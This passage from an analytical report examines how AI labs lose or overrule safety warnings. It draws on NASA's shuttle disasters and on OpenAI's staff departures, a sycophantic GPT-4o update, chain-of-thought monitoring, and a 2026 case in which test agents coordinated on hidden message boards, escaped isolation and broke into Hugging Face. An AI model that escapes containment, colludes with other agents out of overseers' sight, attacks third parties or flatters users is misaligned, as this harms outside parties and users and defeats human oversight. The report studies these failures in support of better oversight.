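| Missed warning | In January 1985, after three very cold nights, hot gas got as far as the backup O-ring; engineers thought such cold unlikely to recur | In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster on Atlantis; engineers reasoned that no serious harm had followed |
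| Official status | NASA lowered the joint's risk rating, then closed the problem a month before the accident | NASA gave the Atlantis strike a lower status than earlier ones and put off the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight |
| Missing data | How cold affects O-ring erosion | What foam does to the wing's front edge |

This process affected only some faults. NASA stopped flights, sometimes for months, when it found cracks or wiring faults that could clearly destroy a shuttle. Problems with O-rings and foam were more ambiguous because several good flights often followed a bad one, the worst incidents looked like freak events, and minor damage happened so often that it seemed routine.

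People can remember a problem and still stop treating it as dangerous. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about both problems and their histories, but that the prevailing belief throughout the agency was that it was safe to fly with them. Each pre-launch review also added a document declaring the shuttle safe to fly. A newcomer searching the files would have found years of approvals, and would have had to go back to the original design requirements to see how far NASA had moved from them. The retrieval test should therefore require finding the first judgement and its reasons, since the latest one may only repeat an earlier mistake.

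The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA managers challenged them to prove the danger, Thiokol's own managers then withdrew the recommendation, and the launch went ahead. This was closer to overruling a warning than to forgetting one, because the people deciding had heard it that evening.

### Does the same thing happen at AI developers?

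Two papers from 2026 apply lessons from these disasters to AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws on Challenger, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. It identifies four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organisational structures that keep information from those responsible for oversight, and outside oversight that loses its independence. It argues that all four are present at the leading AI labs.

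The historical half of the paper draws on unusually thorough investigations and a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in aviation, healthcare, rail, nuclear power, and oil and gas. The half about AI is mostly analogy. For example, Barkett and colleagues say that the burden of proof at AI labs has shifted onto those who argue for caution, as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this came out before 2019, so those three cannot document how today's labs decide on releases.

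Barkett and colleagues' more recent evidence is stronger but still ambiguous. They cite OpenAI's report that in July 2026 AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That is a serious safety failure, but it doesn't show whether staff had seen smaller escapes and come to accept them. They also cite safety researchers who resigned and said that their employers put products first. They concede that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and revised safety policies would also fit a company that is learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether policy changes tend to follow new safety findings or competitors' moves.

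Normalisation also needs a standard to depart from. The shuttle's design requirements ruled out eroded seals, but AI has few settled standards. Barkett and colleagues worry that whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. The idea is easiest to test where a lab has written down its own limit, as in a safety framework, and later allows something beyond it. A fair test would also include organisations that did not drift. Vaughan chose air traffic control for this purpose because it mostly gets things right, according to her biographical note in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2023).

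In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry has yet to learn. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) The lessons include the dangers of constant rushing and of cultures that discourage people from reporting bad news. They illustrate each lesson with earlier accidents and examples from computing.

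Several of the examples are well documented, including a healthcare algorithm that used past spending to judge how ill patients were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. These cases show that the failures happen, but Kroll and colleagues did not try to measure how common they are at AI developers. "Unlearned" also covers several different things. In their account of Silicon Valley Bank, a stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and its risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed after rates rose. Nobody at the bank had forgotten the finding when the model was changed. The developers of the healthcare algorithm never had a warning to forget, because although they worried about bias, they did not realise that spending was a biased measure.

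### Faster feedback

An objection to both papers is that software companies find out about their mistakes much sooner than NASA did. Shuttles flew about five times a year, whereas a popular AI service may handle millions of conversations a day. At a million conversations a day, a fault that appears once in 100,000 would turn up about ten times a day. In the learning equation, new experience arrives constantly, so the stock has little time to run down.

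Kroll and colleagues present evidence that partly supports this objection, although they use it to argue that AI can be managed like other complex systems. Large technology companies use site reliability engineering to keep their services running. Each service has an "error budget", the amount of failure that managers have agreed to tolerate. For instance, a service that aims to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds its budget, the company can delay new features until reliability recovers. Managers can usually override the limit, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards.

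Outages are a favourable case, however, because they are frequent, easy to measure and cost the company money straight away. Severe AI accidents may be rare and depend on unusual conditions, so millions of ordinary conversations provide little evidence about them, and the calculation about quiet years still applies. A clean record for one model is also weaker evidence about a more capable successor, which is a problem for developers that replace their models every few months.

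Frequent feedback can also make a danger seem ordinary. NASA saw foam damage on flight after flight, but the shuttles kept landing safely, so managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance problem.

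## What is lost when AI safety staff leave or their teams are reorganised?

A colleague who remembered the original design requirements could have saved a newcomer at NASA from searching through years of foam approvals. AI developers rely on long-serving staff in the same way, and many of those staff have left or changed jobs since 2024. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI.

### Safety teams at OpenAI since 2024

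In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, a team that worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the same month. Leike complained that the company had put products ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In October Miles Brundage, who had led the AGI Readiness team, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI. His team advised on how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work. OpenAI disbanded that team too and absorbed it into other departments. Early in 2026 it dissolved a third team, Mission Alignment.

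OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. In July 2024 it moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reported that OpenAI announced neither change publicly. By then the company had spread preparedness work across several teams and put a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of governance. The committee's leadership rotates every year, which a spokesperson said was meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives.

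In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job now covered both research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Zeff, who reported the changes for WIRED, added that Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, had announced his departure the same week, after nine years of safety research. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company had now put safety under a research leader for the second time in under two years.

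A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The newspaper has not withdrawn its report, but the two accounts agree on most of the facts. Senior staff in different teams now handle separate subjects, including biological risk and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. The two accounts disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

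### Other companies and the numbers

Safety researchers have also left Anthropic. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within one week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led an Anthropic team working on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users. In a parting letter quoted in Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026), he described "how hard it is to truly let our values govern actions". Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at both companies, quit and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

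Reporters have written much less about safety staff at Google DeepMind and xAI than at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and then at DeepMind, moved to the British government's AI safety institute. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that backs safety research. One departure from each company doesn't show whether either keeps its safety staff longer than OpenAI does. OpenAI may get more coverage partly because its current and former staff talk readily to reporters.

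Figures on retention are scarce. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He said that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by that August, a loss of nearly half in well under a year. This is one person's estimate, made after he had left, and it excludes staff who worked on the safety of existing products. Some of the 16 had also moved to other teams, where they could do similar work.

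When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, five senior staff joined chief executive Sam Altman and other directors on it. Eleven months later, Obsolete found that only two of the five, the head of security and the chief scientist, still had the same or similar jobs.

No public study measures how much knowledge any AI lab has lost. The number of departures is a poor measure of that loss, because a person who leaves may be the only one who knows something important, or may know nothing that colleagues don't.

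### What people take with them

The most obvious loss is the reasoning that nobody wrote down. In the invented case of the security engineer who advised against live passwords, she recorded the results of 40 trial runs in her memo. She might not have mentioned that she first tried a milder rule and dropped it because testers ignored it. After she leaves, her successor may well propose the milder rule again.

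Staff also know who knows what, a kind of knowledge psychologists call transactive memory. It seems to have been weak at OpenAI even before some of the later changes. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised."

A reorganisation can make this kind of knowledge hard to find even if nobody resigns. Suppose that in the summer of 2025 someone at OpenAI wanted to know why the Preparedness team had given a model its biological risk rating a year earlier. Candela was still at the company and could perhaps have explained, but the person asking would have had to know that he had once run the team and now worked on healthcare.

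Some people also have the standing to insist that others listen, which usually comes with their job. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person with a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but if it is right, the company lost little knowledge by reassigning him, since he still worked there, but it moved the person best placed to use that knowledge against a launch. This would not count as forgetting under the retrieval test, because the reasoning is still available. The danger is that decision-makers will overrule it more easily or never ask for it.

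### How long does a reason survive?

Suppose four people know why a company adopted a safeguard, and each has a 75% chance of staying from one year to the next. A given person has a 0.75^3, or 42%, chance of still being there after three years. The chance that at least one of the four remains is

1 − (1 − 0.75^3)^4 ≈ 0.89

Knowledge held by four people therefore seems fairly safe. But Kokotajlo's figures, if they covered a full year, would imply only a 53% chance of staying each year, which would lower the result to about 48%.

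Both results assume that people leave independently of one another, which no longer holds when a team is dissolved. If each person's odds stayed the same but all four always left together, the chance that anyone remained after three years would be 42%, the same as for one person.

The truth is probably between these extremes. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that the company breaks up the team and all four people leave or lose touch with the decisions their knowledge bears on. In a year without a break-up, each person has an 88% chance of staying, which keeps each person's overall yearly chance at 75%. The chance that at least one of them is still there and involved after three years is then about 61%.

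Adding a fifth person to the same team raises that figure by less than one percentage point, because a break-up would remove the fifth person too. If the fifth person instead works elsewhere in the company and has an independent 75% chance of staying each year, the figure rises to 77%. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that a lab worried about losing a reason should make sure people outside the safety team understand it.

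There is some evidence that departures cluster. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the month it closed their team, and Brundage's team closed when he left. Heidecke and Achiam, who had worked at the company for about fourteen years combined, announced in the same week that they were leaving.

### David Robinson's resignation

In early October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. He said he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied major launches, so he probably knew a lot about the judgements behind them. After three and a half years, he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to the essay passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

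That remark could reflect fast growth rather than high turnover. If a company grows tenfold in three and a half years and nobody leaves, nine-tenths of its staff will have joined within that period. Whether the cause is growth or turnover, few people at the company would have first-hand memory of a risk analysis from before 2023.

Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which it releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. If his experience was typical, the company lacked people who could apply what other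 industries had learned from their accidents.

Staff who stay may not pass on what they know either. Robinson said he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. People also postpone writing down the reasons for a decision when the next launch is close, although Robinson did not make that point.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the former staffer as writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also said it was strengthening security in its test environments and working more with outside evaluators.

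### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a 2025 paper about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. Both had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety committees. The table draws on that letter and their posts, as reported in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

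| Person | Work at OpenAI | Their account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR; he says that talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Keeping models open to monitoring, including work with other companies | He kept his managers informed and took sensitive details out of material before sharing it |
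| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email; she says the company gave her access for recruiting, and that she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

All three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied leaking information to the press about how hard its newest models were to monitor. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

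OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the three researchers' work and endorsed the letter's recommendations, including that OpenAI place outside safety auditors inside the company. OpenAI did not say which policies the researchers had broken, and no outside review has publicly tested either account.

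OpenAI's earlier dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024, left a similar gap. He linked the decision partly to a memo he had written. The blogger thezvi summarised his account in *OpenAI #8* and warned that it was only one side.

If the three researchers are right, the dismissals are closer to suppression than to forgetting, whereas if OpenAI is right, it lost some knowledge as a side effect of enforcing a legitimate rule. The loss may be similar either way. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, which would have left him little chance to hand over his work. Some of what he knew was already recorded, because METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August.

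The three also wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". If so, the harm extends to people who still work there, because staff who avoid discussing risks with other teams or outside experts gradually lose track of who else has thought about a problem.

### What former staff can repeat

A company can ask a former employee why it made a decision. Outsiders find this harder, because most departing staff are still bound by confidentiality agreements. Some have also agreed not to criticise their former employer.

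In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. After the report, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI told former staff that it would not take back their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise.

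The dispute over confidentiality continued. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter that year, published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked whether OpenAI followed the strict rules against retaliation that it imposed on its suppliers.

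Confidentiality matters more than non-disparagement to whether a risk analysis survives. A former employee who is free to criticise a company can say that it is careless. To explain why, they may need to describe an unpublished test, the conditions under which a safeguard failed, or a colleague's objection, all of which are probably confidential. The public therefore tends to hear the claim without the reasons or assumptions behind it. The quoted parts of Robinson's essay are mostly about culture and speed and do not set out any particular internal analysis.

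Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model nearly helped someone make a biological weapon could be dangerous, and competitors would like to know how a rival trains its models. But confidentiality also makes it harder to retain knowledge inside the company. An employee who finds an old memo by a former employee can ask its author what it meant, but usually can't share the new model's test results and ask whether the argument still holds.

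### When people move, knowledge can move with them

When safety staff leave a company, the industry may lose much less than the company does. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to Thinking Machines Lab, which Lilian Weng also joined. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the research group from which METR grew. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. A person who can no longer influence one lab's launches may do more good by testing several labs' models.

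Former staff can also remind a company of what it once intended. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. Kokotajlo said the opposition was in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". As he remembered it, developers would evaluate long-term risks, agree on how to respond to dangerous results, and use those agreements as a model for legislation. OpenAI may have forgotten that plan, or it may have had good reasons to oppose this particular bill. We can't tell which from Kokotajlo's recollection, but without it fewer people would know about the earlier plan.

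Some of what departing staff believed may have been wrong. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, prominent AI researchers, thought in 2024 that worries about AI threatening humanity were overblown. On their view, a lab with fewer people working on AGI safety might have corrected its priorities. But shrinking a team would not by itself count as reasoned revision, because it does not answer the concerns the team had raised.

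There is also a case for spreading safety work across a company. Chen told staff in July 2026 that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. A researcher who helps design a model can raise an old warning while the model is still easy to change, whereas a separate team may not see it until shortly before release. As the four-person example suggests, knowledge spread across departments is also more likely to survive the closure of any one of them.

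Platformer describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives lose interest in a safety team, cut its funding and eventually dissolve it in a reorganisation, then announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Nobody may then have the task of looking up old analyses. Rao and Argote found that clear roles reduce the harm from turnover, so spreading the work out is more likely to preserve knowledge if each subject still has a named person responsible for it.

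OpenAI's description of its Preparedness work partly meets that condition. A researcher with a question about biological risk should still know whom to ask. But some dangers involve more than one subject. An AI agent might use its hacking skills to obtain computing power, then use that power to improve itself. Someone worried about that would have to take it to Jain, or hope that the cybersecurity and self-improvement teams discuss it with each other.

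## Why do warnings known to one team fail to reach those who decide?

A company can fail to use what its staff know even if none of them leave. OpenAI has published accounts of two failures in which its staff noticed signs of trouble beforehand. One was a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The other was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The last signs came only days or weeks before each failure, so staff had little time to forget them.

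### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

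Researchers had described the problem well before then. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested, including models from OpenAI. It also found that, in the human preference data developers use for training, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. A developer that trains a model to please its users should therefore expect some sycophancy.

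The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company's own rules also covered the danger. OpenAI says that its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement on the episode links to the "avoid_sycophancy" section of a Model Spec version dated 11 April, two weeks before the update.

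None of OpenAI's tests before launch measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations covered areas such as maths, coding and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although a sycophantic model can also harm well-meaning ones. Some researchers at the company were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but nobody explicitly asked the expert testers to look for it.

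Some of the OpenAI testers who talk to each new model before release reported that one update "felt" slightly off. The other results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users, seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of those users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test could not settle the testers' doubts, because people may well enjoy being flattered. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the testers' unease made it 30% likely that the model was sycophantic. Suppose also that a sycophantic model has a 90% chance of pleasing the trial users and a sound one has a 70% chance. After a good result,

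P(sycophantic) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

On these numbers, the good result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried about sycophancy. It was evidence only that users would like the model at first. OpenAI conceded something similar in its first statement, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

The retrieval test doesn't give a clear result here. The people deciding on the launch could easily have found the published research and the Model Spec, and nothing in OpenAI's account shows that they answered the reasoning in either. That pattern usually indicates overruling, but the testers had reported a feeling and had not identified it as sycophancy. The decision-makers never received the researchers' knowledge in a form they could use, such as a test with a pass mark. They did hear about the testers' unease,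 but gave it less weight than the numbers. Anyone who had connected the research to the testers' reports would have recognized the problem as sycophancy and had a reason to distrust the A/B test.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the metrics looked good. These promises applied to models being prepared for release, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

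### Six weeks of signs before the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they exchanged information on an improvised message board, got online and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and the summary it released the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

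| Date in 2026 | Who at OpenAI knew something | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using a message board, and there had been cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's accounts mention no response |
| 27 June | Security responders | An alert led them to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
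| 5 July | Leaders of the incident response | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, which had failed the night before | Staff took the system offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | Staff running the tests | The system was working again | They resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Nobody, as far as the accounts show | Agents set up a new message board, got online and broke into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
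| 19–20 July | Security responders | A new alert led them to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | They stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

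According to OpenAI, the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. At least two groups in the company could have told them about the board: the team that saw it in May and the responders who had identified it eight days earlier.

Taken alone, the July failure looked like a security flaw in one system that needed repair. OpenAI thought the repair had worked, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported, but the agents had a new message board the day after the tests resumed. Someone who also knew what had happened in May and June would have seen that agents had been getting round their restrictions for about six weeks, in training as well as in tests, and might have asked what they would try once the first route was closed.

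The leaders might not have acted differently. The June responders knew about the message board, and their on-call colleagues still advised letting the run continue.

OpenAI does not name the team that noticed the problem in May, or say whether it wrote anything down or whom it told, so the first question of the retrieval test is hard to answer. The June finding should have been easier to locate, because security staff normally log the alerts they investigate. If they did so here, a newcomer could probably have found the entry by searching for the name of the test. Either way, OpenAI restarted the tests, and its response leaders had not considered what the two groups knew. This is best described as a failure to pass a warning on, although the leaders may also have failed to look.

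The May observation may never have become a risk analysis. "An agent left a message for another agent" describes only an event. A colleague in another department might not see why it mattered unless somebody added that the security of the tests depended on keeping the agents isolated, and that the agents could now pool their discoveries.

### How far to trust the chronology

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported on 6 August that OpenAI had discovered the agents' messages in early July and shut the operation down. But OpenAI later said the message board disappeared only as a side effect of rebuilding the system. Both accounts could be true if some staff knew about the messages and their leaders did not. If the leaders did know, the failure was one of judgement, because they let the tests restart after learning that the agents were communicating.

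The outside investigation does not resolve this. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or the earlier incidents in training, and the investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

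OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why the scope was so narrow and why OpenAI had not stopped the test once it found the message board. The public record of who knew what therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account.

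### Warnings that reached executives

Other warnings did reach people with the power to act. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), whose reporters saw the messages. In a longer version of the article carried by Business Standard, the employees said no extra security measures followed. OpenAI told the Times that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

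If the article summarises the emails fairly, the executives read the warning and overruled it. A release date does not address a concern about whether monitoring is adequate. The warning was also specific, and OpenAI's later account supports it. The company had systems that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in.

Soon after OpenAI admitted its role, the Financial Times reported another set of warnings, citing more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter. According to some of them, OpenAI had received a warning that the way it trained its models might end in a "breakaway hacking incident". The warning followed earlier tests in which models had got out of their environments and tried to do real damage. Testing and security staff were "unsurprised" by the break-in but also "freaked out", according to the passage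 in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*.

OpenAI's own investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, which fits part of this account. But the quoted passages do not identify who gave the warning, who received it or what they replied, so the retrieval test cannot show whether someone overruled the warning or failed to pass it on.

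Some of OpenAI's engineers were discussing the danger in public. On 1 July, four days after the alert that did not stop the run, Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that a model might try to take control of a system "in an overzealous fashion" while attempting to help. The Stack reported that he argued for a stronger type of sandbox, the sealed environment in which an agent runs. On 20 July OpenAI required that type throughout the research environment where the tests had run. His talk doesn't show that he knew about the message board. The stronger sandbox alone also might not have prevented the escape, because OpenAI's early disclosures suggested that the agents got out through a connected service.

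Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and board even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). Some left those conversations believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. The warnings were mainly about outsiders stealing the company's technology, so nobody could have used them to predict this break-in, but they are evidence of how OpenAI treated security concerns in general.

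### Were the alerts only obvious afterwards?

Security teams see many alerts that turn out to be harmless. On 27 June there was reason to expect another, because the agents were taking a hacking test, and scanning a network during one is not surprising. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were harmless, so outsiders can't tell how unusual this one should have looked.

The argument works less well when the signs are taken together. Suppose that before any signs appear, there is a 1% chance that a group of agents will break out and attack somebody. Suppose also that each of three signs (the May observation, the June alert and the July takeover) is five times as likely if the agents are heading for a break-out as if they are not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five for each sign:

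one sign: 1/99 × 5 = 5/99, a probability of about 5%

three signs: 1/99 × 5³ = 125/99, a probability of about 56%

Three teams that had each seen one sign could all reasonably have thought a break-out unlikely, while one person who had seen all three would have thought it more likely than not. The calculation behind this uses invented numbers and exaggerates the effect by treating the signs as independent, when the same habits among the agents probably produced all three. But the combined probability would still be higher than any one team's estimate.

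Whether to stop a run also depends on the costs. If p is the chance of a break-out, L the loss it would cause and C the cost of pausing, a pause is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. At 5%, the loss would have to be more than 20 times the cost of the pause, but at 56% only about twice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the break-in led OpenAI to pause some of its work on models and delay the release of its next model, Astra. That probably cost much more than stopping one test in June would have, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face.

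The hindsight defence is reasonable for the June decision but weak for the restart on 7 July, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal system. It waited only two days before resuming the tests.

The defence also does little to excuse not telling the response leaders about May. Stopping a test over a false alarm is expensive, but sending another team a message takes almost no effort. If every team forwarded everything it noticed, however, important messages would get lost among trivial ones, so a company needs rules about what to pass on.

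OpenAI accepts slightly different degrees of blame in its two documents of 26 August. Both refer to "the benefit of hindsight", but OpenAI concludes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have". Jackson and Ford (2026) were harsher, writing in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company had missed multiple chances to spot the activity since late May.

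### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so it may be that no team recognises it as its responsibility. In August the company was adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan. The protocol will list the teams that must join the response and the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

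Such rules would have required someone to escalate the May observation. But they work only while those teams exist, and OpenAI reorganised its safety staff that same summer.

A second change requires staff to show that an alert is false if they want to let the activity continue. The systems that monitor models' reasoning now page staff at any hour when they raise an alert of the highest severity, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At NASA, by contrast, worried engineers had to prove that a shuttle was unsafe to fly. On 27 June the responders had already traced the alert to real activity by agents, so a rule like this would have favoured a pause. But that alert came from an ordinary cybersecurity tool, and it isn't clear that the 30-minute rule would cover a similar one today.

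OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had already studied this incident and improved its monitors to spot the behaviour involved, so the result may not show how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

The published plan does not require the person approving a restart to search for earlier observations. If a team again noticed something odd but did not recognise it as a reason to escalate, the approver could still miss it.

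## How did labs come to break a training rule they had agreed on?

The monitors that OpenAI did not run on its hacking tests check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. This text often states what the model is about to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

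This kind of monitoring depends on a training rule that developers should not reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly supported the reasoning behind the rule in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that they broke it, mostly by accident.

### Why grading the reasoning can backfire

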